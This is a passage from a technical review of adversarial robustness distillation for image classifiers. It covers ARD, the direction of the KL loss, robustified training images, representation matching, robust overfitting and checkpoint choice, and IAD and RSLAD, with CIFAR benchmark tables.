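When λ is 1, the true label still guides the attack but is no longer a training target. ARD and TRADES both pull the network's prediction on the attacked image towards a prediction on the clean one, but TRADES uses the network's own prediction and ARD uses the teacher's.

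Since the teacher receives only clean images, its logits can be computed in advance and stored, so it need not run during training. Goldblum and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the attacked image, but both clean and robust accuracy fell. Training with an attack that maximised the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Adding an ordinary distillation term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply lowered robust accuracy.

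### The direction of the KL divergence

The formula in the ARD paper lists the student's distribution before the teacher's, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) prints it in the same order. Read literally, it would mean KL(student ‖ teacher). The code instead computes KL(teacher ‖ student), using PyTorch's built-in KL loss. That function computes KL(target ‖ prediction), according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *KL loss and log_softmax*, and in distillation the target is the teacher's soft label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also writes the ARD loss with the clean-image distribution first.

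The two directions of the KL divergence train the student differently, because KL(student ‖ teacher) also contains the student's entropy, which training can change. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two when distilling a language model, and KL(teacher ‖ student) gave a lower cross-entropy on the data, 2.42 against 2.70. That experiment involved no adversarial attacks, so it is only weak evidence about robust image classifiers.

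PyTorch's default setting also divides the divergence by the number of classes. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point this out in the code for *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, and they multiply the term by 10 on CIFAR-100 to match its size on CIFAR-10. The division matters mainly when the loss also contains the true label, because with the teacher term alone it acts like a change in the size of the weight updates. In the ARD paper's CIFAR-100 setting, with λ at 0.93 and a temperature of 5, the formula multiplies the teacher term by about 23 and the label term by 0.07. Dividing by 100 classes reduces the teacher term's multiplier to about 0.23.

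### What a soft label changes

The effect of the teacher is easiest to see in the gradient with respect to the student's logits. At a temperature of 1 it is the student's probability minus the target's, for each class:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the student's output on an attacked image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). PGD-AT uses the hard label as its target, and ARD uses the teacher's output on the clean image, here (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

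| Target | Target probabilities | Gradient with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Teacher's soft label | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |

Training moves the logits against the gradient, so both targets raise the score of the first class and lower the other two. The hard label's gradient on the correct class is 2.5 times as large, and it never reaches zero because a softmax output can't be exactly 1. Once the student's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the soft label's gradient is zero, while the hard label's is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the student becomes more confident than the teacher, with an output of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04), the soft label's gradient is (0.2, −0.14, −0.06), and training lowers the student's confidence.

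Reversing the KL divergence would make the gradient at the starting point about (−0.21, 0.09, 0.12), so the choice of direction makes little difference in this example. At temperature T, both sets of probabilities come from logits divided by T, and multiplying the loss by T² makes the gradient T times the difference between them.

The soft label's easier target may help a small network under attack. Training on hard labels pushes the network toward near certainty on every attacked image, which a network with few weights may be unable to reach. To match the soft label in the example, the student only has to give the correct class a logit about 1.25 higher than the next one, after which that image no longer affects the weights.

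### A student more robust than its teacher

ARD gave much better results than distillation on clean images, including for the teachers whose students had failed. Goldblum and colleagues compared the students with networks trained directly against PGD, again under a 20-step attack:

| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 76.54% | 44.46% |
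| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | PGD-AT | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ARD, PGD-AT ResNet-18 teacher | 79.49% | 51.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, PGD-AT ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | PGD-AT | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, PGD-AT WideResNet teacher | 55.47% | 27.64% |

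The MobileNetV2 student of the ResNet-18 reached 50.22% robust accuracy, 5.8 points more than its teacher, and was also more accurate on clean images. The teacher was weak, which makes this result less surprising. A MobileNetV2 trained directly against PGD was already more robust than the teacher, and in 2020 Pang and colleagues got 53.58% from a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, under a ten-step attack with restarts. The gain over PGD-AT on the same small network is a fairer measure of what ARD adds. That gain was 3.3 points with the ResNet-18 teacher and 3.5 with the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.8 points, and the student came within a point of its teacher.

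On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet teacher's robust accuracy was 12 points higher than the other teacher's, but their MobileNetV2 students differed by only 0.2 points. The WideResNet's student was 6.2 points below its teacher in robust accuracy. On clean images, it was about 3 points more accurate than the other student.

Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with teachers that had no robustness. A MobileNetV2 student reached 44.61% robust accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-18 as its teacher and 42.51% with an ordinary WideResNet. Most of an ARD student's robustness therefore comes from the attack on the student during training. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-18 with the PGD-AT one added 5.6 points.

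The gains held up under the stronger tests of the time. With 1,000 steps of PGD, the WideResNet's student scored 49.98% and the PGD-AT MobileNetV2 scored 46.51%. With 20 steps and 100 restarts, they scored 50.30% and 46.79%. AutoAttack, which did not yet exist, would probably have lowered all four figures.

ARD tolerated some weight on the true labels better than clean distillation did. With 5% of the weight on true labels, the student distilled from the WideResNet reached 84.70% accuracy on clean images and 46.28% under attack, both better than the MobileNetV2 trained with TRADES. With 30%, robust accuracy fell to 25.18%. Shao and colleagues gave true labels half the weight in their comparison, and their ARD student reached only 20.73% robust accuracy. They acknowledged that ARD is more robust without the label term but has considerably lower clean accuracy.

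### The training cost

On a single graphics card, training a MobileNetV2 took 41.06 hours with ARD, 41.09 hours with PGD-AT and 5.13 hours with distillation on clean images. These times exclude training the teacher. Every student needs its own PGD attack, so ARD does not provide the hoped-for saving in computation on further students. The extra computation produces a more robust small network.

Goldblum and colleagues also built a faster version, Fast-ARD, on "free" adversarial training. With four repeats of each batch, it trained a MobileNetV2 to 83.51% clean and 37.07% robust accuracy in 5.15 hours. Clean distillation from the same WideResNet took the same time but gave only 21.69% robust accuracy, and free training without a teacher gave 23.13%. Full ARD's robust accuracy was 13 points higher than Fast-ARD's. Running ARD with fewer attack steps saves less time than Fast-ARD but loses less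 robustness. With four steps, ARD reached 46.49% robust accuracy, about as much as ten-step PGD-AT.

### Robustified training images

A PGD-trained network can also help make other networks robust without supplying soft labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used one to rewrite the training images in order to test an explanation of adversarial examples. The proposed explanation is that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change, and ordinary training uses these patterns because they are useful. If so, a network trained on images without them should be fairly robust even if it never sees an attack.

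They made the new images as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 with PGD, using an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, 7 steps and a step size of a fifth of the budget.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as the starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the activations in the network's last layer before the logits are close to those for x.
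4. Store the result with the label of x.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores still comes from the randomly chosen image, so it has no connection with the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on the rewritten images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean | Robust, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
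| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| PGD training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

As a control, they rewrote the images with an ordinary network instead of a robust one. Training on those images gave 87.68% accuracy on clean images and 0.82% under attack at the smaller budget, so the robustness did come from the PGD-trained network. That robustness also held against attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The experiment supports the explanation, but at a budget of 0.5 the new network kept less than a third of the robust accuracy of PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 5 points lower.

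These budgets are also small. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an $L_2$ length of about 1.7. When Vaishnavi and colleagues tried robustified images at an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, robust accuracy was between 1.1% and 1.2%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Making the images took about six hours on one graphics card. After that, training each student takes no more computation than ordinary training, and anyone can reuse the images.

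### Matching representations

Vaishnavi and colleagues skip the rewritten images and train the student to reproduce the robust network's internal activations directly. With $g_T(x)$ and $g_S(x)$ for the activations of teacher and student in the last layer before the logits, the loss on clean images is

$$L = \lambda\,\big(-\log q_y(x)\big) + L_R\big(g_S(x), g_T(x)\big)$$

where $L_R$ measures how far apart the activations are, on CIFAR-10 by the angle between them. The weight λ is very small, 0.005 in their main experiment, but it cannot be zero, because the activation term gives no gradient to the student's final layer. If the two networks have activations of different lengths, an extra layer in one of them makes the lengths equal.

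They compared this method with robustified images and with soft labels on clean images. The student was always a ResNet-50, the teacher was a ResNet-18 or a VGG11 (an older, simpler design), and the $L_2$ budget was 1.0. The test attack was APGD, the version of PGD with an automatic step size:

| Method | Teacher | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | none | 82.97% | 48.49% |
| Robustified images | ResNet-18 | 80.47% | 1.22% |
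| Soft labels on clean images | ResNet-18 | 83.72% | 2.83% |
| Soft labels on clean images | VGG11 | 80.12% | 20.89% |
| Representation matching | ResNet-18 | 80.80% | 46.18% |
| Representation matching | VGG11 | 78.53% | 47.24% |

Representation matching came within 1.3 to 2.3 points of PGD training in robust accuracy and lost 2 to 4 points on clean images. The teacher's activations seem to contain much more of what makes it robust than its ten output probabilities do.

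At the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, PGD-AT on a ResNet-50 took 1,808 minutes and gave 85.50% clean and 48.38% robust accuracy. Matching the representations of a ResNet-18 teacher took 32 minutes and gave 80.32% and 48.67%. Part of the time saved came from Wong and colleagues' general speed-ups, which Vaishnavi and colleagues applied to the student. PGD-AT with the same speed-ups took 193 minutes and reached 83.73% and 50.47%. Compared with this baseline, representation matching was about six times as fast, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower and its robust accuracy 1.8 points lower. When Vaishnavi and colleagues counted the teacher's training as well, the speed-up shrank to about 2.7 times on average. They tested with APGD on the cross-entropy loss only, so the full AutoAttack might lower some of the robust accuracies.

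The method saves time because the teacher is smaller and quicker to train than the student, but it does worse with a large teacher and a small student. With a ResNet-50 teacher and an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, a VGG11 student scored 23.74%, about half the 46.08% it reached with PGD-AT. A ResNet-18 student scored 40.56%. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that small networks have trouble learning the features of a more complex one.

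In *MixACM*, Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran into the same limit with a related method. They train the student to match the teacher's strongest activation in each channel of several layers, on images blended from pairs of training images. A WideResNet-34-10 student reached 90.76% on clean images and 53.93% under AutoAttack, where a student trained on soft labels alone scored 0%. But a WideResNet-10-1 student, with about 0.2% of the parameters of its WideResNet-28-10 teacher, scored 1.15% under PGD-20. The same small network scored 38.85% when trained directly against PGD.

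## Robust overfitting and the choice of teacher checkpoint, 2020 to 2021

Researchers usually save a copy of a network's weights, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one pass through the training images). In ordinary training the last checkpoint is normally about the best. But Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that in PGD-AT, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls by several points, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting. Anyone who trains a teacher with PGD-AT therefore has to choose a checkpoint. The choice also matters when PGD-AT is the baseline, because a weak baseline makes distillation look better than it is.

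### How a teacher is trained

Many later teachers share most of the settings that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10:

- Training runs for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images.
- The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one batch at a time.
- The learning rate, which scales each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150.
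- Weight decay is 0.0005.
- The attack on every batch is PGD-10 with its usual settings.

The later papers *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) and *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) follow the same schedule. Both use momentum of 0.9, which smooths out noise between batches in the weight updates. Lee and Chung also randomly crop and mirror the training images, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice.

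One epoch takes 391 weight updates, so a full run takes about 78,000 updates and, at 11 forward and backward passes per update, about 860,000 passes. Large updates keep the weights from settling. When the learning rate drops and the updates become ten times smaller, the weights settle and accuracy jumps within an epoch or two. Robust overfitting usually begins just after that jump.

### The size of the loss

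Rice and colleagues first saw the effect when they trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop and ended at 48.6%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in the meantime, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have kept the worse network. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

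| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet result is the least certain. It comes from further training of a network that another group had released, and the network's final robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 9 points across epochs.

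Robust overfitting also appeared with TRADES, with $L_2$ budgets and with one-step FGSM training. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it reduces robustness to the same attack used in training, so it shows up only on images outside the training set.

The timing suggests that the learning-rate drop causes robust overfitting, but the evidence is mixed. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before any drop. Rice and colleagues also tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. All of them still overfitted, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as the one from the schedule with sudden drops. Lowering the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 at epoch 100 raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 0.7 points, but robust accuracy still declined afterwards.

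A larger network did not prevent the decline either. In ordinary deep learning, very large networks often generalise better than medium-sized ones, even though they can memorise the training set, and adversarial training showed the same benefit from size. A network twice as wide as the WideResNet-28-10 beat it both at its best and at the end of training, but still fell 7 points between the two, from 58.2% to 51.2%.

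### Why early stopping matched TRADES

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, when accuracy on held-out images stops improving. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping accounts for nearly all the robustness that new training methods had gained over PGD-AT since 2017. They concentrated on TRADES because it had the best published result at the time.

The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training, with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but its public code stops early, after epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran the code for longer, with the 2017 learning-rate schedule, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Under the same 20-step attack, their early-stopped PGD-AT network reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% that the TRADES paper reports for TRADES. The TRADES paper had compared a TRADES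 network near its peak with a PGD-AT network from the end of training.

Their own, stronger version of PGD lowered both peaks by about a point, to 56.8% for PGD-AT and 55.0% for TRADES. Neither test used AutoAttack. In AutoAttack tests that Pang and colleagues ran later in 2020, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES scored 1.6 points higher than one trained with PGD-AT. Early stopping therefore explains most of the original gap of almost ten points, but TRADES may still have a small advantage.

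### Other remedies

Early stopping limits the damage without explaining it, so Rice and colleagues also tested common remedies for ordinary overfitting. Cutout masks a random square of each training image. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier has labelled. They trained a ResNet-18 with each one:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
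|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| $L_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

For early stopping, the final robust accuracy is that of the checkpoint chosen on the held-out images. The paper also tests stronger weight decay, for which it gives two different final figures, 44.8% and 48.6%, both lower than the figure for early stopping. Penalties large enough to prevent the decline in robust accuracy also kept the network from fitting the training images well, so its best robust accuracy fell.

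Extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. Training with it did not show severe overfitting, but robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points across epochs, even after training had converged. The 59.8% figure is the highest value in that range, so it probably overstates the method's robustness somewhat. Each epoch also took twice as much computation.

Another remedy is to average the weights over time. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes a common version, which keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after every training step:

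$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \rho\,\bar\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta$$

The averaged copy is often much more robust than the latest weights, but it eventually overfits too, because older values make up a shrinking share of the average. With ρ at 0.999, for example, weights from before the learning-rate drop make up only about 2% of the average ten epochs after it.

### A network as its own teacher

Distillation can also limit robust overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined it with weight averaging. They first trained two networks with the student's architecture, one with PGD-AT and one with ordinary training. They then used both as teachers for the student, which trained on its own adversarial examples. The robust teacher is the same size as the student and uses the same training images, so any gain must come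 from the way the student trains.

With x′ for the image that PGD has altered to fool the student, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_1\big(-\log q_y(x')\big) + \lambda_2 T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{rob}(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big) + \lambda_3 T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{std}(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

Here q is the student's distribution, $p_{rob}$ is the robust teacher's and $p_{std}$ is the ordinary teacher's, and both divergences use probabilities at temperature T. Zhu and colleagues, who reproduced the method, report recommended weights of 0.25 for the true label, 0.5 for the robust teacher and 0.25 for the ordinary one. They write the student's distribution first in each divergence, as the ARD paper did. Unlike in ARD, the teachers take the attacked image as input, so they have to run throughout training.

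The soft labels should help late in training, when the network already fits most attacked training images. It can then lower a hard-label loss further only by growing more confident about those images or by memorising the difficult ones, and soft labels remove most of that pressure. Chen and colleagues call this smoothing the logits, and they also smooth the weights by averaging them. They tested the combination on five datasets with PGD-AT, TRADES and FGSM training, and used attacks generated on other networks to rule out gradient masking.

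Zhu and colleagues compared the two-teacher loss with PGD-AT and with ARD from the same robust teacher:

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT (the teacher) | 83.06% | 46.70% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ARD | 83.13% | 48.05% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Two teachers | 83.52% | 48.08% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT (the teacher) | 56.21% | 21.55% |
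| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ARD | 56.65% | 23.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Two teachers | 56.46% | 23.47% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT (the teacher) | 85.24% | 50.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | ARD | 83.39% | 51.57% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Two teachers | 86.25% | 51.70% |

In all three cases the students were 1.2 to 1.9 points more robust than a teacher of their own size. Adding the ordinary teacher made the students almost no more robust than ARD alone did. On the WideResNet, however, the two-teacher student was 2.9 points more accurate on clean images than the ARD student. On the ResNet-18 the difference was less than half a point in either direction.

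Chen and colleagues had treated the ordinary teacher and weight averaging as essential, but *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the PGD-AT teacher alone can prevent robust overfitting if its settings are right. It presents an algorithm that finds these settings automatically, and with them the gap between best and final accuracy stayed close to zero. The original combination was sensitive to the settings of weight averaging, such as the epoch at which averaging starts, and with some choices it no longer prevented overfitting reliably.

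Results from Zi and colleagues also indicate that distillation reduces overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the usual number of epochs for each method and then with 300, and measured each network's best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack:

| Training | Epochs | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 100 | 45.83% | 43.64% | 2.2 |
| PGD-AT | 300 | 44.73% | 40.99% | 3.7 |
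| ARD | 200 | 49.19% | 48.90% | 0.3 |
| ARD | 300 | 49.70% | 48.72% | 1.0 |

The ARD students had a larger teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, so their higher accuracy is weak evidence about self-distillation. But their much smaller losses suggest that soft labels from a suitable teacher reduce overfitting. Lee and Chung later found that confident teachers reduce it much less.

### One network, several baselines

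The checkpoint helps explain why papers report such different AutoAttack results for the same basic experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT:

| AutoAttack | Clean | Source | Epochs | Weight decay | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.70% | 83.06% | Zhu and colleagues | 200 | 0.0002 | Best, under PGD-10 |
| 45.83% | 83.38% | Zi and colleagues | 100 | 0.0002 | Best, under PGD-20 |
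| 43.64% | 84.44% | Zi and colleagues | 100 | 0.0002 | Last |
| 40.85% | 84.27% | Lee and Chung | 200 | 0.0005 | Probably last |

The second and third rows come from the same training run, so the 2.2-point difference between them is due entirely to the checkpoint. The first two rows are both best checkpoints and differ by only 0.9 points. Their schedules differ, and their training attacks probably do too. Zi and colleagues followed each baseline's original settings, which for PGD-AT would mean seven steps, while Zhu and colleagues used ten.

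Lee and Chung do not say which checkpoint produced their 40.85%, but their other results suggest it came from the end of training. Their network scored only 42.34% under PGD-20, while a very similar ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained with the same weight decay, schedule and training attack reached 53.3% under PGD-10 at its best. The ten extra attack steps are unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 40.85% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.14. It is also very close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues measured at the end of their 300-epoch run.

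In 2020, Pang and colleagues reported 48.51% for this network with the default settings of Rice and colleagues, which is higher than any figure in the table. It is 7.7 points above the lowest, a gap larger than most gains that papers report for a new distillation method.

Comparing methods at the end of training also favours distillation, because PGD-AT loses more robustness than ARD in the last epochs. In the experiments of Zi and colleagues, ARD led PGD-AT by 3.4 points when both used their best checkpoints and standard schedules, and by 7.7 points at the end of the 300-epoch runs. The larger gap is a fair measure of how well ARD resists overfitting, but someone who already stops early should expect a gain closer to 3.4 points.

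### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

In the first two rows of the table, the "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, and the final score comes from the same images. This is a mistake in principle, because test images should play no part in building the network. The highest test score among many checkpoints is likely to be due partly to luck as well as to the quality of the network.

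Distillation can repeat the mistake of choosing checkpoints on the test set. Zhu and colleagues chose their teachers by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, so the test images influenced the choice of teacher before the student began training. If researchers also choose the student's checkpoint this way, the test images influence the result twice.

The usual remedy is a validation set of images held out from training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and picked the ResNet-18 checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. Choosing on the test set thus raised the result by only about 0.2 points here, much less than the differences between the published baselines.

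A sample of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint, even though a robust accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a sample of that size. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so much of the error is the same for all of them and does not affect their order. Robust overfitting also lowers robust accuracy by several points, which makes the worst checkpoints easy to identify. The test-set error could be larger when accuracy varies a lot from epoch to epoch, as it did with the extra unlabelled images.

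Choosing the best checkpoint on a validation set still requires choosing a metric. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the checkpoints with the highest robust accuracy and the highest clean accuracy are often different. In the 100-epoch run of Zi and colleagues, the last checkpoint was 1.1 points better on clean images and 2.2 points worse under AutoAttack. A teacher is meant to produce a good student, and its own accuracy can be a poor guide to that. Goldblum and colleagues found in 2019 that a teacher 12 points more robust than another made a MobileNetV2 student only 0.2 points more robust. A more direct test would be to distil a student from each of several teacher checkpoints and compare the students on the validation images, which would take one adversarial training run per student.

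## Students that trust the teacher only in part, 2021 to 2023

ARD uses the teacher's soft labels only as the target for the student's output on the attacked image. Three methods from 2021 to 2023 use the teacher differently. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) mixes the teacher's output with the student's own on images where the teacher performs badly under attack. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) also uses the teacher's soft labels to guide the attack. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) runs the teacher during the attack, so the teacher's output changes with the image.

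### The losses side by side

Like PGD-AT, every method alternates between attacking the student and updating its weights. In the table, p is the teacher's distribution, q the student's, x the clean image, x′ the attacked image and y the true label.

| Method | The attack raises | Training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | −log q_y(x′) | KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) |
| IAD | −log q_y(x′) | w · KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) + (1 − w) · KL(q(x) ‖ q(x′)) |
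| RSLAD | KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) | α · KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) + (1 − α) · KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)) |
| AdaAD | KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′)) | KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′)) |

IAD computes the weight w separately for each image, while RSLAD's α is a constant. ARD and IAD need the true label to generate the attack, but RSLAD and AdaAD never use it. The table puts the target first in each divergence, as Lee and Chung do in their comparison of ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD.

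### IAD and the teacher's mistakes

Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher correctly classified a steadily smaller share of the student's adversarial examples as distillation went on. They think this happens because the teacher learned to resist attacks on itself and has never seen the student's examples, which become harder as the student becomes more robust. Ordinary distillation does not have this problem, because its images stay the same.

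However, ARD's target is the teacher's fixed output on the clean image, so a teacher's mistake on the attacked image does not put a wrong label into the loss. The mistake still matters indirectly, because it shows that the teacher's clean answer does not hold across the whole box, and the student is trained to give that answer everywhere in the box.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

1. The teacher classifies both the clean image and the attacked image correctly. The student should rely on the teacher.
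2. The teacher classifies the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly. The student should rely partly on the teacher and partly on its own output for the clean image.
3. The teacher classifies both images wrongly. The student should rely only on its own output, because the teacher's soft label would act like a wrong label.

As training went on, the first group shrank and the second grew. IAD replaces these cases with a smooth weight, the teacher's probability for the true class on the attacked image, raised to a power β:

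$$w = \big(p_y(x')\big)^{\beta}$$

The usual β is 0.1, which keeps the weight high. A teacher probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.99, and 0.5 gives 0.93. Even at 0.01, when the teacher is almost certainly wrong, the weight is still 0.63. The formula therefore never comes close to the third case, in which the student should ignore the teacher.

In the published version of IAD, the teacher term has a constant weight of 1, and only the student's own term has a varying weight, 1 − w. Keeping the teacher's weight constant made little difference. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the constant weight gave 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.09% clean accuracy, compared with 48.59% and 83.33% for the original weight.

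The student's own output is a poor target early in training, so IAD can begin with a warm-up period in which w is fixed at 1 and the student learns only from the teacher. On CIFAR-10, warm-ups of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 epochs gave between 48.37% and 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, with no clear trend. The published result, 48.66%, is the highest of the five.

The student's own term is the same as the TRADES penalty, and Zhu and colleagues tried giving it a fixed weight instead of the varying weight 1 − w. A fixed weight of 4 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.14% to 55.78% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.34%. Accuracy rose only from 50.74% to 51.29% under a PGD attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's difference between logits as its loss, so the varying weight mainly protects clean accuracy.

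IAD took 182 seconds per epoch with a ResNet-18, and ARD took 156. Zhu and colleagues also added the student's own term to Chen and colleagues' two-teacher loss, which raised AutoAttack accuracy by about half a point.

### PGD-AT and TRADES networks as teachers

Zhu and colleagues trained teachers with both PGD-AT and TRADES, using ten attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Each student had the same design as its teacher, so these experiments measure the effect of the teacher's training method and do not test compression. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet figures for IAD come from the first version of the paper, with the original weighting.

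| Network | Teacher's training | Teacher | ARD student | IAD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.66% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 50.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 50.37% | 51.57% | 52.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.00% | 51.08% | 52.29% |

PGD-AT teachers were less robust than TRADES teachers, and their students improved on them more. On the ResNet-18, the IAD student gained 2.0 points over its PGD-AT teacher and 0.7 over its TRADES teacher. But a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES alone scored 49.47%, higher than either student of the PGD-AT teacher. If robustness is the aim, someone who has to train the teacher first would do better to train the small network once with TRADES.

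The case for a PGD-AT teacher is stronger on the WideResNet. The two IAD students differed by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack, although their teachers differed by 1.6. The student of the PGD-AT teacher classified 84.10% of clean images correctly, and the other student 82.89%. Distilling from a PGD-AT teacher gave the same robustness as TRADES training alone and 1.2 points more clean accuracy, but took roughly twice as much training.

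The first version of the paper also compared the two kinds of teacher on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In all five pairs of teachers across the three datasets, the more robust teacher produced the more robust IAD student. That teacher was trained with TRADES in three pairs and with PGD-AT in two, the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 variant on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, the PGD-AT teacher scored 18.04% and its student 18.74%, against 15.86% and 17.90% with TRADES. For students of the same size as their teachers, the teacher's robustness predicted the student's robustness better than the teacher's training method did.

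IAD's lead over ARD looks much larger on these harder datasets, but the ARD results are doubtful. A WideResNet trained with ARD on CIFAR-100 scored 16.36%, far below its PGD-AT teacher's 27.46%. The cause may be the setting of λ. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for ARD on CIFAR-100, and in their formula λ weights the true label, whereas Goldblum and colleagues use the same kind of parameter to weight the teacher. Other groups did not see ARD fail this way. Zi and colleagues got 25.65% from a ResNet-18 trained with ARD on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.79% from PGD-AT.

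### RSLAD and the soft label in the attack

Zi and colleagues noticed that TRADES, which had beaten PGD-AT, can be seen as distillation in which the network is its own teacher. They concluded that the better methods all used soft labels from a robust network, and built RSLAD, which uses the teacher's output on the clean image as the target in the attack and in both parts of the training loss, one for attacked images and one for clean images. The temperature is 1. The best results came from giving the attacked images five times the weight of the clean ones, though any ratio above 1 worked about as well.

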